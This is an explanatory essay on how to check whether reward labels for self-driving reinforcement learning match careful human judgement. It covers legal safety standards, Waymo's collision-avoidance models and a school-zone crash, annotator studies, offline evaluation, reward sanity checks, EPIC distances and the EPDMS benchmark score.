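The law offers a standard that doesn't depend on any one person's taste. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of principles for assessing whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. Under Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better with automated vehicles than without them, an aim that 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also quotes.

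A system could meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers as a group cause 100 serious crashes over some distance, and that careful and competent drivers would cause 40. A system that causes 60 would make the roads safer if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would cause more serious crashes than careful and competent drivers.

The principles are not final. The government published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles, and responses were due by 9 September 2026. The government's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the behaviour of careful and competent drivers under five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and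 reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. According to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, ministers planned to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027.

These themes cover more than the Surrey formula does, but they don't give a number for any particular moment. To get one, somebody has to decide what a careful and competent driver would have done. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses computer models for this. One of them, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict (the situation that could lead to a crash).

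*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's system in simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 conflicts where the simulated car had to respond to another road user's dangerous behaviour, Waymo's system prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

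Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON. Beating it is therefore a demanding test of how a car reacts, though a difference of two crashes in 16 is small. They tested only whether a car avoids a collision once a conflict has begun, which they distinguish from avoiding the conflict in the first place. Much of good driving is avoiding conflicts, for example by slowing down where the driver can't see.

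A newer Waymo model is meant to include some of that work. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, which treats driving as an effort to minimise surprise. According to Waymo (2026), the simulated driver updates its beliefs as a situation develops, tracks uncertainty about what other people intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or both. Waymo says the model can also anticipate a risk and avoid entering a conflict, and that it needs no human annotation, so it could run on thousands of scenarios.

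A team could use such a model to check reward labels by testing whether driving that the model avoids also earns less reward. But the model's designers still have to decide how cautious a careful driver is, much as the Surrey designers had to choose a cutoff for the safety flag. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which uses the model to assess its own cars, so it would help to have independent evidence that real drivers people consider careful behave like the model.

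### A collision near a school

A recent collision shows why it matters when the comparison with a careful driver begins. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

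Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify because Waymo hadn't released a video.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Waymo's comparison can be entirely correct without answering this question, because "the same situation" appears to mean that the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph when the child stepped out.

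A rough calculation shows how much that starting speed matters. Over a given distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes off 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15², so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car doing 15 mph. Waymo's modelled human slows from 17 mph to 14, which takes off 17² − 14² = 93, so a person with those slower reactions might not have touched the child if they had approached at 9 mph. This ignores that the child would have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived, and it doesn't show that a careful driver would have chosen either speed.

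The standards lead to different judgements of this event. The car was below the posted limit when it hit her, and by Waymo's account it hit her more gently than an attentive human would have. The investigation into whether it had been careful enough beforehand was still open when the NTSB published its preliminary facts in March.

The Surrey reward would have been little help in the seconds before the child appeared. The designers made it for zebra crossings, and she crossed in the middle of a block. With no crossing in view and nobody visible in the road, its risk factors would be low and the flag would probably be off, so driving at 25 mph would earn more than 17. A person asked to label that moment might well put safety first because a school was nearby, which the program cannot take into account.

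Crash statistics measure safety without requiring agreement on what a careful driver would do. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault, and sorts some crashes by how much the impact changed a vehicle's speed. About 43% of the collisions it reported to the regulator involved a change of less than 1 mph, which usually leaves only dents and scratches. Crash counts can show whether a fleet is getting safer, but they can't be used to test the label on a single frame, and they leave out the times a car frightens pedestrians without hitting them.

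### When the annotator misses a pedestrian

Many of these conflicts arise because people want different things. A problem can also arise with a single annotator, as in the frame where the Surrey program flagged a pedestrian crossing behind a road sign but the annotator marked the scene safe.

If the annotator's judgement is the standard, that answer is correct by definition and the program was wrong to detect the pedestrian. Hardly anyone would accept this. But if the annotator was wrong, something other than their verdict made the scene unsafe, presumably the chance that the car would hit someone. The standard is then safety, and the program could be right even if every annotator disagreed with it.

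If the standard is the annotator's judgement, every disagreement counts against the program. If the standard is the actual danger, the annotator can be wrong too, so low agreement could be the fault of either. A team that treats agreement as proof of alignment but blames the annotator for disagreements has switched standards, which would make almost any result look good.

One reply is that the target is what people would judge if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think, rather than their first impression. The Surrey annotator would presumably have changed the answer on learning that somebody was crossing behind the sign. On this view, the annotator made a mistake, but human judgement is still the standard.

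The reply works because a verdict of "safe" combines a belief about the scene with a decision about what the car should do. A person can be wrong about whether a pedestrian is behind the sign, and better information corrects that mistake. But two people who have seen everything can still disagree about how much the car should slow down for a pedestrian at that distance. A designer who wants human-aligned labels needs people's answers to this question of judgement.

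But "all the relevant information" can't include what happened next, because a reward label grades an action taken before anyone knew the outcome. Almost everyone who knows that a child is about to run into the road will say that 17 mph is too fast, while someone who knows that nobody ran out may call the same speed fine. The car's decision is fairly compared with the judgement of a person who noticed everything that could be seen at the time but didn't know what would happen next.

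### Measuring an informed judgement

Nobody can observe a perfectly informed judgement, but researchers can give people more information and see whether their answers change. A study could work like this:

1. People look at a frame for a few seconds, mark it safe or unsafe, and say why.
2. They see the frame again with as much time as they want, the preceding few seconds of video, the car's speed, and a box around every pedestrian and vehicle. They can change their answer.
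3. A second group sees only the fuller version, in case people in the first group stick to their original answers out of consistency.
4. A third group also sees the next few seconds, which shows how much hindsight alters the verdict.

If someone switches to "unsafe" and says they hadn't noticed the pedestrian, their first answer was a factual mistake. If people still disagree with the program after seeing everything, that is much better evidence that its label doesn't reflect their judgement.

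The study has to recheck frames on which the program and the annotators originally agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the program's score but can't lower it. Suppose they agreed on 300 of 500 frames, or 60%. Given more information, people change their minds on 60 of the other 200 and side with the program, which raises agreement to 72%. But if the researchers also recheck the 300, people might change their minds on 15 of them, perhaps because both they and the program had missed someone. The correct figure would then be 69%.

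The boxes could also influence people's answers, because people may take a bright outline around a pedestrian as a hint that the scene is dangerous. Drawing boxes around everything in every frame, including people standing well away from the road, would weaken the hint but might not remove it. A2D2's continuous sequences have no annotations, so someone would also have to draw the boxes first.

More information might not make people agree, either. Song and colleagues used something close to considered judgement when they refined a written guideline during labelling and then checked every label against it. They also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. That makes sense for a test with one right answer per pair, but the ambiguous pairs may be the ones well-informed people would disagree on. A study of what people think about those pairs should keep them and report how opinions divide.

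For some purposes, an uninformed reaction is the right thing to measure. A pedestrian who jumps back from a car that was always going to stop was still frightened, and learning about the car's braking distance later doesn't change that. The students in Basu and colleagues' study are a harder case. Most preferred a driving style they thought was their own, though they were often wrong, and the study doesn't show whether they would still have preferred it after learning whose it was. A manufacturer trying to attract customers might care about the first reaction, while one choosing settings for years of daily use would want to know whether it lasts.

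The parts of the Surrey reward therefore need different standards. For the safety flag, the best test is how people judge the moment after seeing every pedestrian in the scene. Those judgements wouldn't settle the weights, which determine how long passengers must wait to spare a pedestrian some risk. Researchers would have to ask passengers and pedestrians about that trade-off separately, and if the two groups want different weights, someone would still have to choose between them.

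## What can checks without any human data establish?

People's judgements of driving are slow and expensive to collect, so it helps to know how much a team can find out about its reward labels before asking anyone. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, a study from the chip company Nvidia, looked at how researchers in driving, robotics and other fields test a score for good behaviour. They found four common methods:

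- People choose the better of two actions, and the score should be higher for the one they chose (preference selection).
- A team uses the score to train or choose a policy, which should then do better in the real world (deployment performance).
- The score grades planned paths against recordings, and policies that do well on it should also do well when they drive in a simulator that reacts to them (agreement with closed-loop tests).
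- People mark examples of driving as reasonable or unreasonable, and the score should tell them apart (quality classification).

Preference selection and quality classification need people's judgements, while the other two methods can work without them if the team has another measure of good driving, such as a crash count. Sun and colleagues chose the two that need people because real-world trials of a driving policy are often too costly and closed-loop scores may also be flawed. A team without annotators can run cheaper tests in a simulator or examine the reward formula directly.

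### Matching the simulator's reward

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Asodia and colleagues compared two sets of reward labels for simulated driving. One set came from the method they would use on real recordings, which estimates distances from the camera image, and the other came from the CARLA simulator. Histograms of the two sets covered about the same range, from −10 to 3, and had similar peaks, though the rarer values matched less well.

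CARLA supplies the distances but not the formula, and the team appears to have used its own formula for both sets of labels. For the simulation labels, it took the distance from the simulator. It attributes the mismatches to sensor readings and estimated distances, and the peaks in both histograms to the same safety flag. The team doesn't specify whether the flag for the simulation labels came from the neural network or from CARLA's exact map of the scene. If the network produced the flag for both sets, the comparison didn't test the flag.

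The match is therefore evidence about perception. In the earlier example, the program estimated that a child 10 metres away was 15.5 metres away. With the invented weights and a speed of 8 m/s, that error reduces the safety penalty from about 3.2 to about 2.1. A comparison with the simulator can reveal such errors.

Comparing the two sets of labels can't reveal a badly chosen weight. If the designers had set the penalty for danger far too low, both sets would be wrong in the same way and would match as well as before. With no penalty for danger, they would probably match better, because errors in distance would no longer affect the labels.

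Two histograms can also look alike when the labels behind them disagree. If a program labels one dangerous moment safe and one safe moment dangerous, the errors can cancel out in the totals. Something similar happened with the Audi recordings, where the program and the annotator flagged similar numbers of frames but mostly different ones. Comparing labels frame by frame is a much stricter test than comparing histograms, and in a simulator a team can do it without extra work.

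Even a frame-by-frame match in CARLA would be weak evidence of a match on real streets, because the Surrey network learned to recognise roads and pedestrians from images made by the same simulator.

### Counting collisions

A more demanding test is to train a policy on the labels and check whether it hits pedestrians. The Surrey team did this in CARLA, with 100 drives for each combination of traffic density (low, medium or high) and occlusion (pedestrian partly or fully hidden). In the April version, the busiest setting had 50 pedestrians, of whom 40% ran and 30% crossed unexpectedly.

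That version compared policies trained on the camera-based labels with policies trained on the simulator's labels. Across all six conditions, the policies trained on camera-based labels had 26 collisions in 600 drives, and those trained on the simulator's labels had 29. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, although the team called the camera-based policies the most robust.

In the January 2026 revision, Asodia and colleagues compared their labels with labels from a vision-language model and with a zero-label baseline. For the baseline, they set the reward to zero in 50 of the 100 recorded drives and kept the rewards in the other 50, so the test compares labelling all the data with labelling half of it.

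They trained policies with three offline algorithms. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings, to avoid overrating untried ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this problem by learning only from recorded actions. Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization (BPPO) first imitates the recorded driver, then improves on that in small steps.

To judge the differences in success rates, we need to know how much they would vary by chance. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n drives, the standard error of the difference is

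$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With rates of 91% and 89% over 100 drives each, this is about 4.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction. Here are the success rates in high traffic for IQL and BPPO, with approximate intervals:

| Algorithm and occlusion | Surrey labels | Zero-label baseline | Difference in points (95% interval) |
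|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, partial | 98% | 95% | +3 (−2 to +8) |
| IQL, full | 91% | 89% | +2 (−6 to +10) |
| BPPO, partial | 90% | 91% | −1 (−9 to +7) |
| BPPO, full | 91% | 89% | +2 (−6 to +10) |

Every interval includes zero. Pooling the four rows gives 370 successes out of 400 against 364, a difference of 1.5 points with an interval from about −2 to +5. Across all three algorithms and conditions, the policies trained on the Surrey labels had 54 collisions in 1,800 drives, and those trained on the baseline had 58. The Surrey collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points lower than the baseline's to 0.9 points higher.

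If the true collision rates were 3.0% and 3.2%, as these totals suggest, the team would need roughly 96,000 drives with each set of labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those drives would only measure these particular policies more precisely. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that retraining from a different random starting point could produce policies that crash more or less often.

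A more basic weakness of the test is that a policy may do well without much help from the labels. In the April version, the recorded drives came from a policy that had already learned by trial and error in CARLA and succeeded in 85% to 100% of its own test drives, depending on the conditions. BPPO begins by imitating that policy. To find out how much the rewards contribute, a team could shuffle the labels at random among the recorded frames and train again. If the resulting policies crash just as rarely, the collision test can't be used to tell good labels from bad ones.

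The training algorithm can also cause a policy to fail, whatever the labels. Policies trained with CQL often stalled until time ran out, in 58% of drives with the Surrey labels and 61% with the baseline. Policies trained with IQL and BPPO on the same labels succeeded in about nine out of ten drives in high traffic, so the labels alone can't explain the stalling. Stalling also distorts the collision count, because a car that never reaches the crossing can't hit anyone on it.

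Even a large, well-controlled test would measure only crashes, and people also care about other things. In April's high-traffic drives, cars trained on the camera-based labels stopped a little over 4 metres from pedestrians on average, while cars trained on the simulator's labels stopped about 3 metres away. The team counts the longer distance as an advantage. Pedestrians might agree, but passengers delayed by the wider gap might not, and the simulator provides no data on what either group prefers.

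### Estimating a policy's score from the recordings

Testing a policy in a simulator is practical, but the labels are meant for real recordings, and testing a policy on real roads is expensive. As an alternative, Asodia and colleagues suggest offline policy evaluation, which uses only the recorded drives to estimate how well a new policy would do.

The simplest version gives more weight to recorded drives that resemble what the new policy would do. If π is the new policy and π_b the driver in the recordings, the estimate from n drives is

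$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]\sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

The product in brackets is how many times more likely the new policy is than the original driver to take the actions in that drive. The final sum is the drive's total reward, computed from the labels.

In the earlier invented example, a car that brakes for a hidden pedestrian earns 1.0 in total, and a car that drives on and hits the person earns −8.4. Suppose the recordings contain one drive of each kind, from a driver who brakes half the time. For a new policy that brakes 90% of the time, the braking drive has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the other has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The policy's estimated score is (1.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 8.4)/2, or 0.06. The estimated score for a policy that brakes only 10% of the time is −7.46, so the estimate correctly ranks the cautious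 policy higher.

If the designer had set the collision penalty too low, so that driving on earned 1.1, the cautious policy would score 1.01 and the reckless one 1.09. The arithmetic would still be right, but the reckless policy would come out ahead because the evaluation would use the same wrong labels that trained the policy. Offline policy evaluation can help a team find out whether an algorithm has learned what the labels reward, but it can't show whether the labels reward the right thing.

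It is also hard to do accurately on long drives, because the weights multiply at every step. The Surrey recordings average 221 steps per drive. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the original driver to take each recorded action, the drive gets a weight of 1.05²²¹, or about 48,000, and can outweigh all the others. Researchers have developed better estimators, but Asodia and colleagues describe the problem as persistent, with little recent progress.

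A team could avoid relying on its own labels by replacing the reward in the final sum with a separate measure, such as whether the car crashed. But ordinary recordings contain too few crashes for this to work well.

### Sanity checks on the formula

Some faults are visible in the reward formula before anyone trains a policy. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a problem with the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning. The last column of this table shows how the Surrey reward, which is newer than their review, does on the same checks.

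| Check | What to look for | The Surrey reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | Penalises speed near a pedestrian even if no harm follows |
| Preference order | A higher total for a drive that people agree is worse | Depends on the unpublished weights |
| Indifference points | Tolerance of more risk than people accept | Depends on the unpublished weights |
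| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that earns extra reward | CQL policies stall, but a stationary car earns nothing |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | No term for traffic law or for hitting another vehicle |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | ζ and η both penalise reaching a pedestrian |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to get better results from a policy | No account of how the team chose the weights |
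| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | No values for ζ, η, μ or ξ |

Shaping means adding rewards that guide a system towards good behaviour, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. It can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. Eight of the ten papers they examined in more detail had shaped rewards. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true goal or discussed whether it was safe. In one, the designers acknowledged that their car didn't take the best path, partly because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

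All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until a policy drove satisfactorily. This can hide a fault in the reward, because a reward that works with one algorithm and amount of training may fail if either changes. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a drive.

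The checks on preference order and indifference points use three imaginary trips. In the first the car arrives safely, in the second it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Almost everyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. Knox and colleagues could calculate totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the trip with the crash a higher total than the trip where the car stays parked.

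The invented weights for the Surrey formula show how the calculation works. A car moving at 8 m/s with the flag down earns 0.8 points every tenth of a second, which is one point per metre. If the flag goes up 10 metres before the car hits someone, those last 10 metres cost about 179 points. Ignore the smoothness term and suppose that a collision ends the trip. The totals are:

| Trip length | Arrives | Stays parked | Crashes halfway |
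|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | +200 | 0 | −89 |
| 1 km | +1,000 | 0 | +311 |

The order is right on the short trip, but on the longer one crashing earns more than staying parked, because the reward for covering 490 metres outweighs the penalty for hitting a person. If the program misses the pedestrian altogether, this trip earns 500.

A correct order doesn't mean that the reward treats risk sensibly. The indifference point is the chance of arriving, p, at which setting off has the same expected total as staying parked:

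$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}.$$

For the 200-metre trip this gives p = 89/289, or about 31%. With these weights, a perfect optimiser would set off if it had a 32% chance of arriving and a 68% chance of hitting someone. It would accept one collision every 189 metres. To require 100,000 kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to raise the penalty for the final approach to about 100 million points, about 560,000 times its current value.

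Published rewards also did badly on this check. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, going by a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

With an enormous penalty, a system that still drives badly might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues say that a good starting policy can prevent this, as can a penalty that starts small and grows to its true size as the driving improves. A starting policy is easy to obtain in offline learning, since the algorithm can begin by imitating the recorded driver.

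These checks need no annotators, but someone, even if only the designer, must still rank the outcomes. This is hardly a problem when one outcome is a crash, but other people may disagree with the designer about closer calls, such as whether a slightly wider gap is worth a 20-second wait. Like people's choices in REvolve, the checks also apply to whole stretches of driving rather than single frames.

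Designers can also choose trips that don't expose the fault. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe how a reward that works in the scenes its designer tried can produce bad driving in a new one. Their program looks for such scenes. It treats the designer's weights as evidence of what the designer wants, and counts other weights as plausible if they would also give the car's behaviour a high score in the scenes tested so far. It then proposes a new scene that should narrow down the possibilities most, and the designer revises the weights if the car behaves badly there.

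He and Dragan tried this on a simplified task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane around obstacles and other vehicles. The method found harder test scenes and improved the reward faster, both with simulated designers and with robotics experts. A similar search could find crossings where small changes to the Surrey weights would change whether the car stops, but the designer would still have to judge whether stopping was right.

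### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A team could measure how far its reward is from a better one instead of looking for individual faults. Subtracting one set of labels from the other isn't enough, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same driving. Doubling every label, for example, doesn't change which policy is best.

Potential shaping gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a car might earn a bonus for getting nearer its destination and lose it again by turning back. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a good comparison should treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only in this way, because they have the same optimal policies.

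EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, does this in two stages. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC to train policies, gives the formulas. The first stage converts each reward r into a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\right].$$

Here S and S′ are randomly chosen states and A is a randomly chosen action. If one reward includes potential shaping, the Φ terms cancel out. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

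$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Four steps can illustrate the second stage alone. The Surrey formula, with the invented weights, scores them at −3.21, −0.82, 0.38 and 0.78. Doubling all four scores leaves the distance at 0. But if a second program misses the pedestrian in the first step and labels that step 0.78 instead of −3.21, the correlation drops from 1 to about −0.07 and the distance rises to 0.73.

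*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. According to the paper, a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward predicts how well policies trained on the learned reward will do, even in new environments. *STARC* (2023) provides a more general framework for such comparisons.

EPIC has limits even when a true reward is available. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those they were trained on, where their values can be inaccurate. In driving, random pairs of states could put a car at a crossing in one frame and on a motorway in the next. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every label, which matters if trips vary in length, because an extra point per step would reward a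 car for taking longer to arrive.

The main obstacle for human-aligned labels is that nobody has the true reward. EPIC would be a good way to compare the Surrey formula using estimated distances with the same formula using exact ones, or to check whether the team changed the formula's weights between versions or only rescaled the labels. But to measure distance from human judgement, the team would need a reward that already represented that judgement, and they could then label the recordings with that reward directly. Another designer's formula isn't a safe substitute. Sun and colleagues found that EPDMS, a widely used rule-based score for planned paths, was only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing reasonable from unreasonable driving in difficult scenes.

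### Replacing people with a script

A scripted annotator is a program that answers the questions a researcher would otherwise put to people. It usually scores two pieces of behaviour with its own reward function and chooses the one with the higher total. It can make thousands of these comparisons at almost no cost.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, used a related scripted annotator for simulated motorway driving. It was a trained policy that suggested better actions when a car made mistakes. The reward behind it gave 1.5 points for high speed and 0.2 for a lane change, and deducted 0.5 for low speed and 1.7 for a crash. Before rescaling, two steps at high speed therefore earned more points than a crash lost. A car that learned to satisfy this annotator would be aligned with another hand-built reward.

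Scripts are useful for testing an algorithm because the researcher knows the right answer. Jiang and colleagues could add random errors to the script's suggestions and see how many their method tolerated. They also ran a small study with 500 corrections from people. In Pong, the script tended to hit the ball with the corner of the paddle, while the policy trained on people's corrections used more of the paddle's surface. In motorway driving, the policy trained on people's corrections drove fast, overtook often and crashed in 22% of drives. These results show that the method works with people, but not how often people and the script would agree about the same moment.

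The best direct evidence on whether scripted labels match human judgment comes from outside driving. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people's choices with those of a script using a standard hand-built reward. The task was for a simulated two-legged figure to learn to stand, walk or run, and fifty people watched each pair of clips and picked the better example. In the first round, when everyone judged the same clips, the majority and the script chose the same clip in 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running.

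Part of the disagreement arose because people often judged two clips equally good, while the script always gave one a higher total, even if only slightly. A driving reward would likewise rank a car that stops 4.1 metres from a pedestrian above or below one that stops at 4.2 metres, although hardly anyone would care about the difference.

The researchers also trained policies on both sets of answers. After the first round, policies trained on people's answers did better on all three tasks. By the end of training, those trained on the script's answers were ahead. For standing, they reached 96% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-built reward, compared with 61% for those trained on people's answers. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the figure is close to the target behaviour. They may be right, but they measured success with the same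 hand-built reward that the script used to choose its answers. If people wanted something slightly different, a policy that learned to do it would score lower.

Running had the lowest agreement in the first round, yet the two kinds of policy ended that round with almost the same score (101% and 96%). Metcalf and colleagues infer that labels don't have to agree closely to produce similar policies. This also weakens the case for using collision tests to validate labels.

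Standing and walking are simpler to judge than driving, where people may want different things from the same car. The nearest driving equivalent is the Surrey program, which acts as a scripted annotator when it sets the safety flag. It missed most of the real frames that a person had marked unsafe.

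## Can recordings of human driving replace annotators?

Every recording of a human driver contains some human judgement, because the driver chose when to brake and how much room to leave. A team without annotators could test its scores against those choices. Song and colleagues describe a consistency check of this kind. If a score reflects what experienced drivers consider good driving, trained drivers' paths should score near the maximum. If they don't, either the score is a poor measure of good driving or the drivers made mistakes.

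Passing the check proves little, since a formula that gave every path the maximum score would also pass. Failing it is more informative, and EPDMS, the rule-based score for planned paths, partly fails.

### How EPDMS grades a path

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use EPDMS to score driving systems on a benchmark called NAVSIM v2. Starting from one recorded moment, a system plans the next four seconds of driving. A simulator carries out the plan, and a program checks the result against a map and the positions of other road users. This gives nine sub-scores, which the program combines as

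$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5(EP + TTC) + 2(LK + HC + EC)}{16}.$$

*MORE* (2026) and *WA-JEPA* (2026), which also use the benchmark, explain several of the rules. The last column of this table gives the averages that Song and colleagues found for human drivers on the benchmark's test split.

| Sub-score | What it checks | Possible values | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
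| NC, no at-fault collision | The car causes no collision (hitting a static object costs less) | 0, ½, 1 | 1.00 |
| DAC, drivable area | The car stays on the drivable surface | 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| DDC, driving direction | The car doesn't drive the wrong way | 0, ½, 1 | 1.00 |
| TLC, traffic lights | The car obeys the lights | 0, 1 | 0.97 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance covered, as a share of what a reference program would cover | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
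| TTC, time to collision | The car doesn't come close to an imminent collision | 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| LK, lane keeping | The car is never more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over 2 seconds | 0, 1 | 0.87 |
| HC, history comfort | The plan is comfortable given how the car was already moving | 0, 1 | 0.98 |
| EC, extended comfort | The car's motion doesn't change sharply between one plan and the next | 0, 1 | 0.90 |

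The total score multiplies the first four sub-scores by a weighted average of the other five, so a zero on any of the first four makes the total zero. Progress and time to collision have the largest weights in the average.

Cao and colleagues tested the score against a simulator in which the system keeps reacting as the drive unfolds. Across 83 planning programs, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.89. They left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of the comparison because the simulator couldn't measure them, so the result can't show whether lane keeping deserves its weight. They also don't claim that the score predicts how a car will do on real roads.

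### What trained drivers score

Song and colleagues found that human paths average 0.90 on the test split and 0.92 on the training split. Progress and lane keeping have the lowest averages, and the researchers concentrated on those two.

The averages allow a rough breakdown of the ten points missing on the test split. Progress accounts for about 4 points (0.13 × 5/16), lane keeping for less than 2 (0.13 × 2/16) and extended comfort for just over 1. Traffic lights account for almost 3, more than lane keeping, because a failure there sets the whole scene's score to zero. The breakdown is only rough because the program multiplies the sub-scores within each scene before averaging, so multiplying the averages doesn't reproduce the result. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points this out about an earlier version of the score.

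Trained drivers probably didn't run red lights in 3% of scenes. Some of these penalties may come from data errors, which Cao and colleagues mention as a cause of undeserved penalties. If so, a consistency check can also expose faulty labels, even when people agree on what good driving is.

The progress score has a different problem, which is that its reference distance comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planning program. A driver who covers 14 metres where the program would cover 20 scores 0.70. Song and colleagues call this reference "context-blind". A driver who slows down for a reason the program can't take into account loses points, while PDM-Closed gets the full progress score on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard.

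### A swerve around an obstacle

Suppose a stopped van partly blocks the lane. The human driver moves over by 0.7 metres for two and a half seconds and covers 95% of the reference distance. Another possible path stays in the lane behind the van and covers 70%. Both are otherwise perfect:

$$\text{swerve: } \frac{5(0.95+1)+2(0+1+1)}{16} = 0.86, \qquad \text{stay in lane: } \frac{5(0.70+1)+2(1+1+1)}{16} = 0.91.$$

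The slower path scores higher. Leaving the lane lowers the faster path's score by 2/16 of a point. To offset that, the faster path would need 40 percentage points more progress than the slower one, but it has only 25 more.

Song and colleagues' annotator preferred the human path in 608 of the 663 pairs that set lane keeping against progress, so would probably have picked the swerve. In some of these pairs the human left the lane, as in the example. In others the human stayed in the lane and the alternative left it to get further. Song and colleagues report that the annotator almost always preferred the human path in both situations.

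Adjusting the weights can't reproduce both preferences. A second scene could have the same numbers with the roles reversed, so that the human stays in the lane and covers 70% while the alternative swerves and covers 95%. EPDMS would again give 0.91 for staying and 0.86 for swerving, which now matches the annotator's preference. If a designer raised the weight on progress until the swerve won in the first scene, it would also win in the second, because the sub-scores are identical. The formula has no term for the reason for swerving, which is what differs between the two scenes.

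In the other 503 pairs, which differ only in progress, EPDMS always ranks the faster path higher. The annotator preferred the slower human path in 304 of them, so EPDMS disagreed with the annotator about 60% of the time. Over the whole test set, which the team picked for its difficulty, EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The much simpler rule of always choosing the human path would match the annotator on 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78%), slightly more than the 76% that the team's specially trained vision-language model reached without being told which path was the human's. The recordings are thus good evidence of this annotator's preferences about lane keeping but weak evidence of their preferences about speed.

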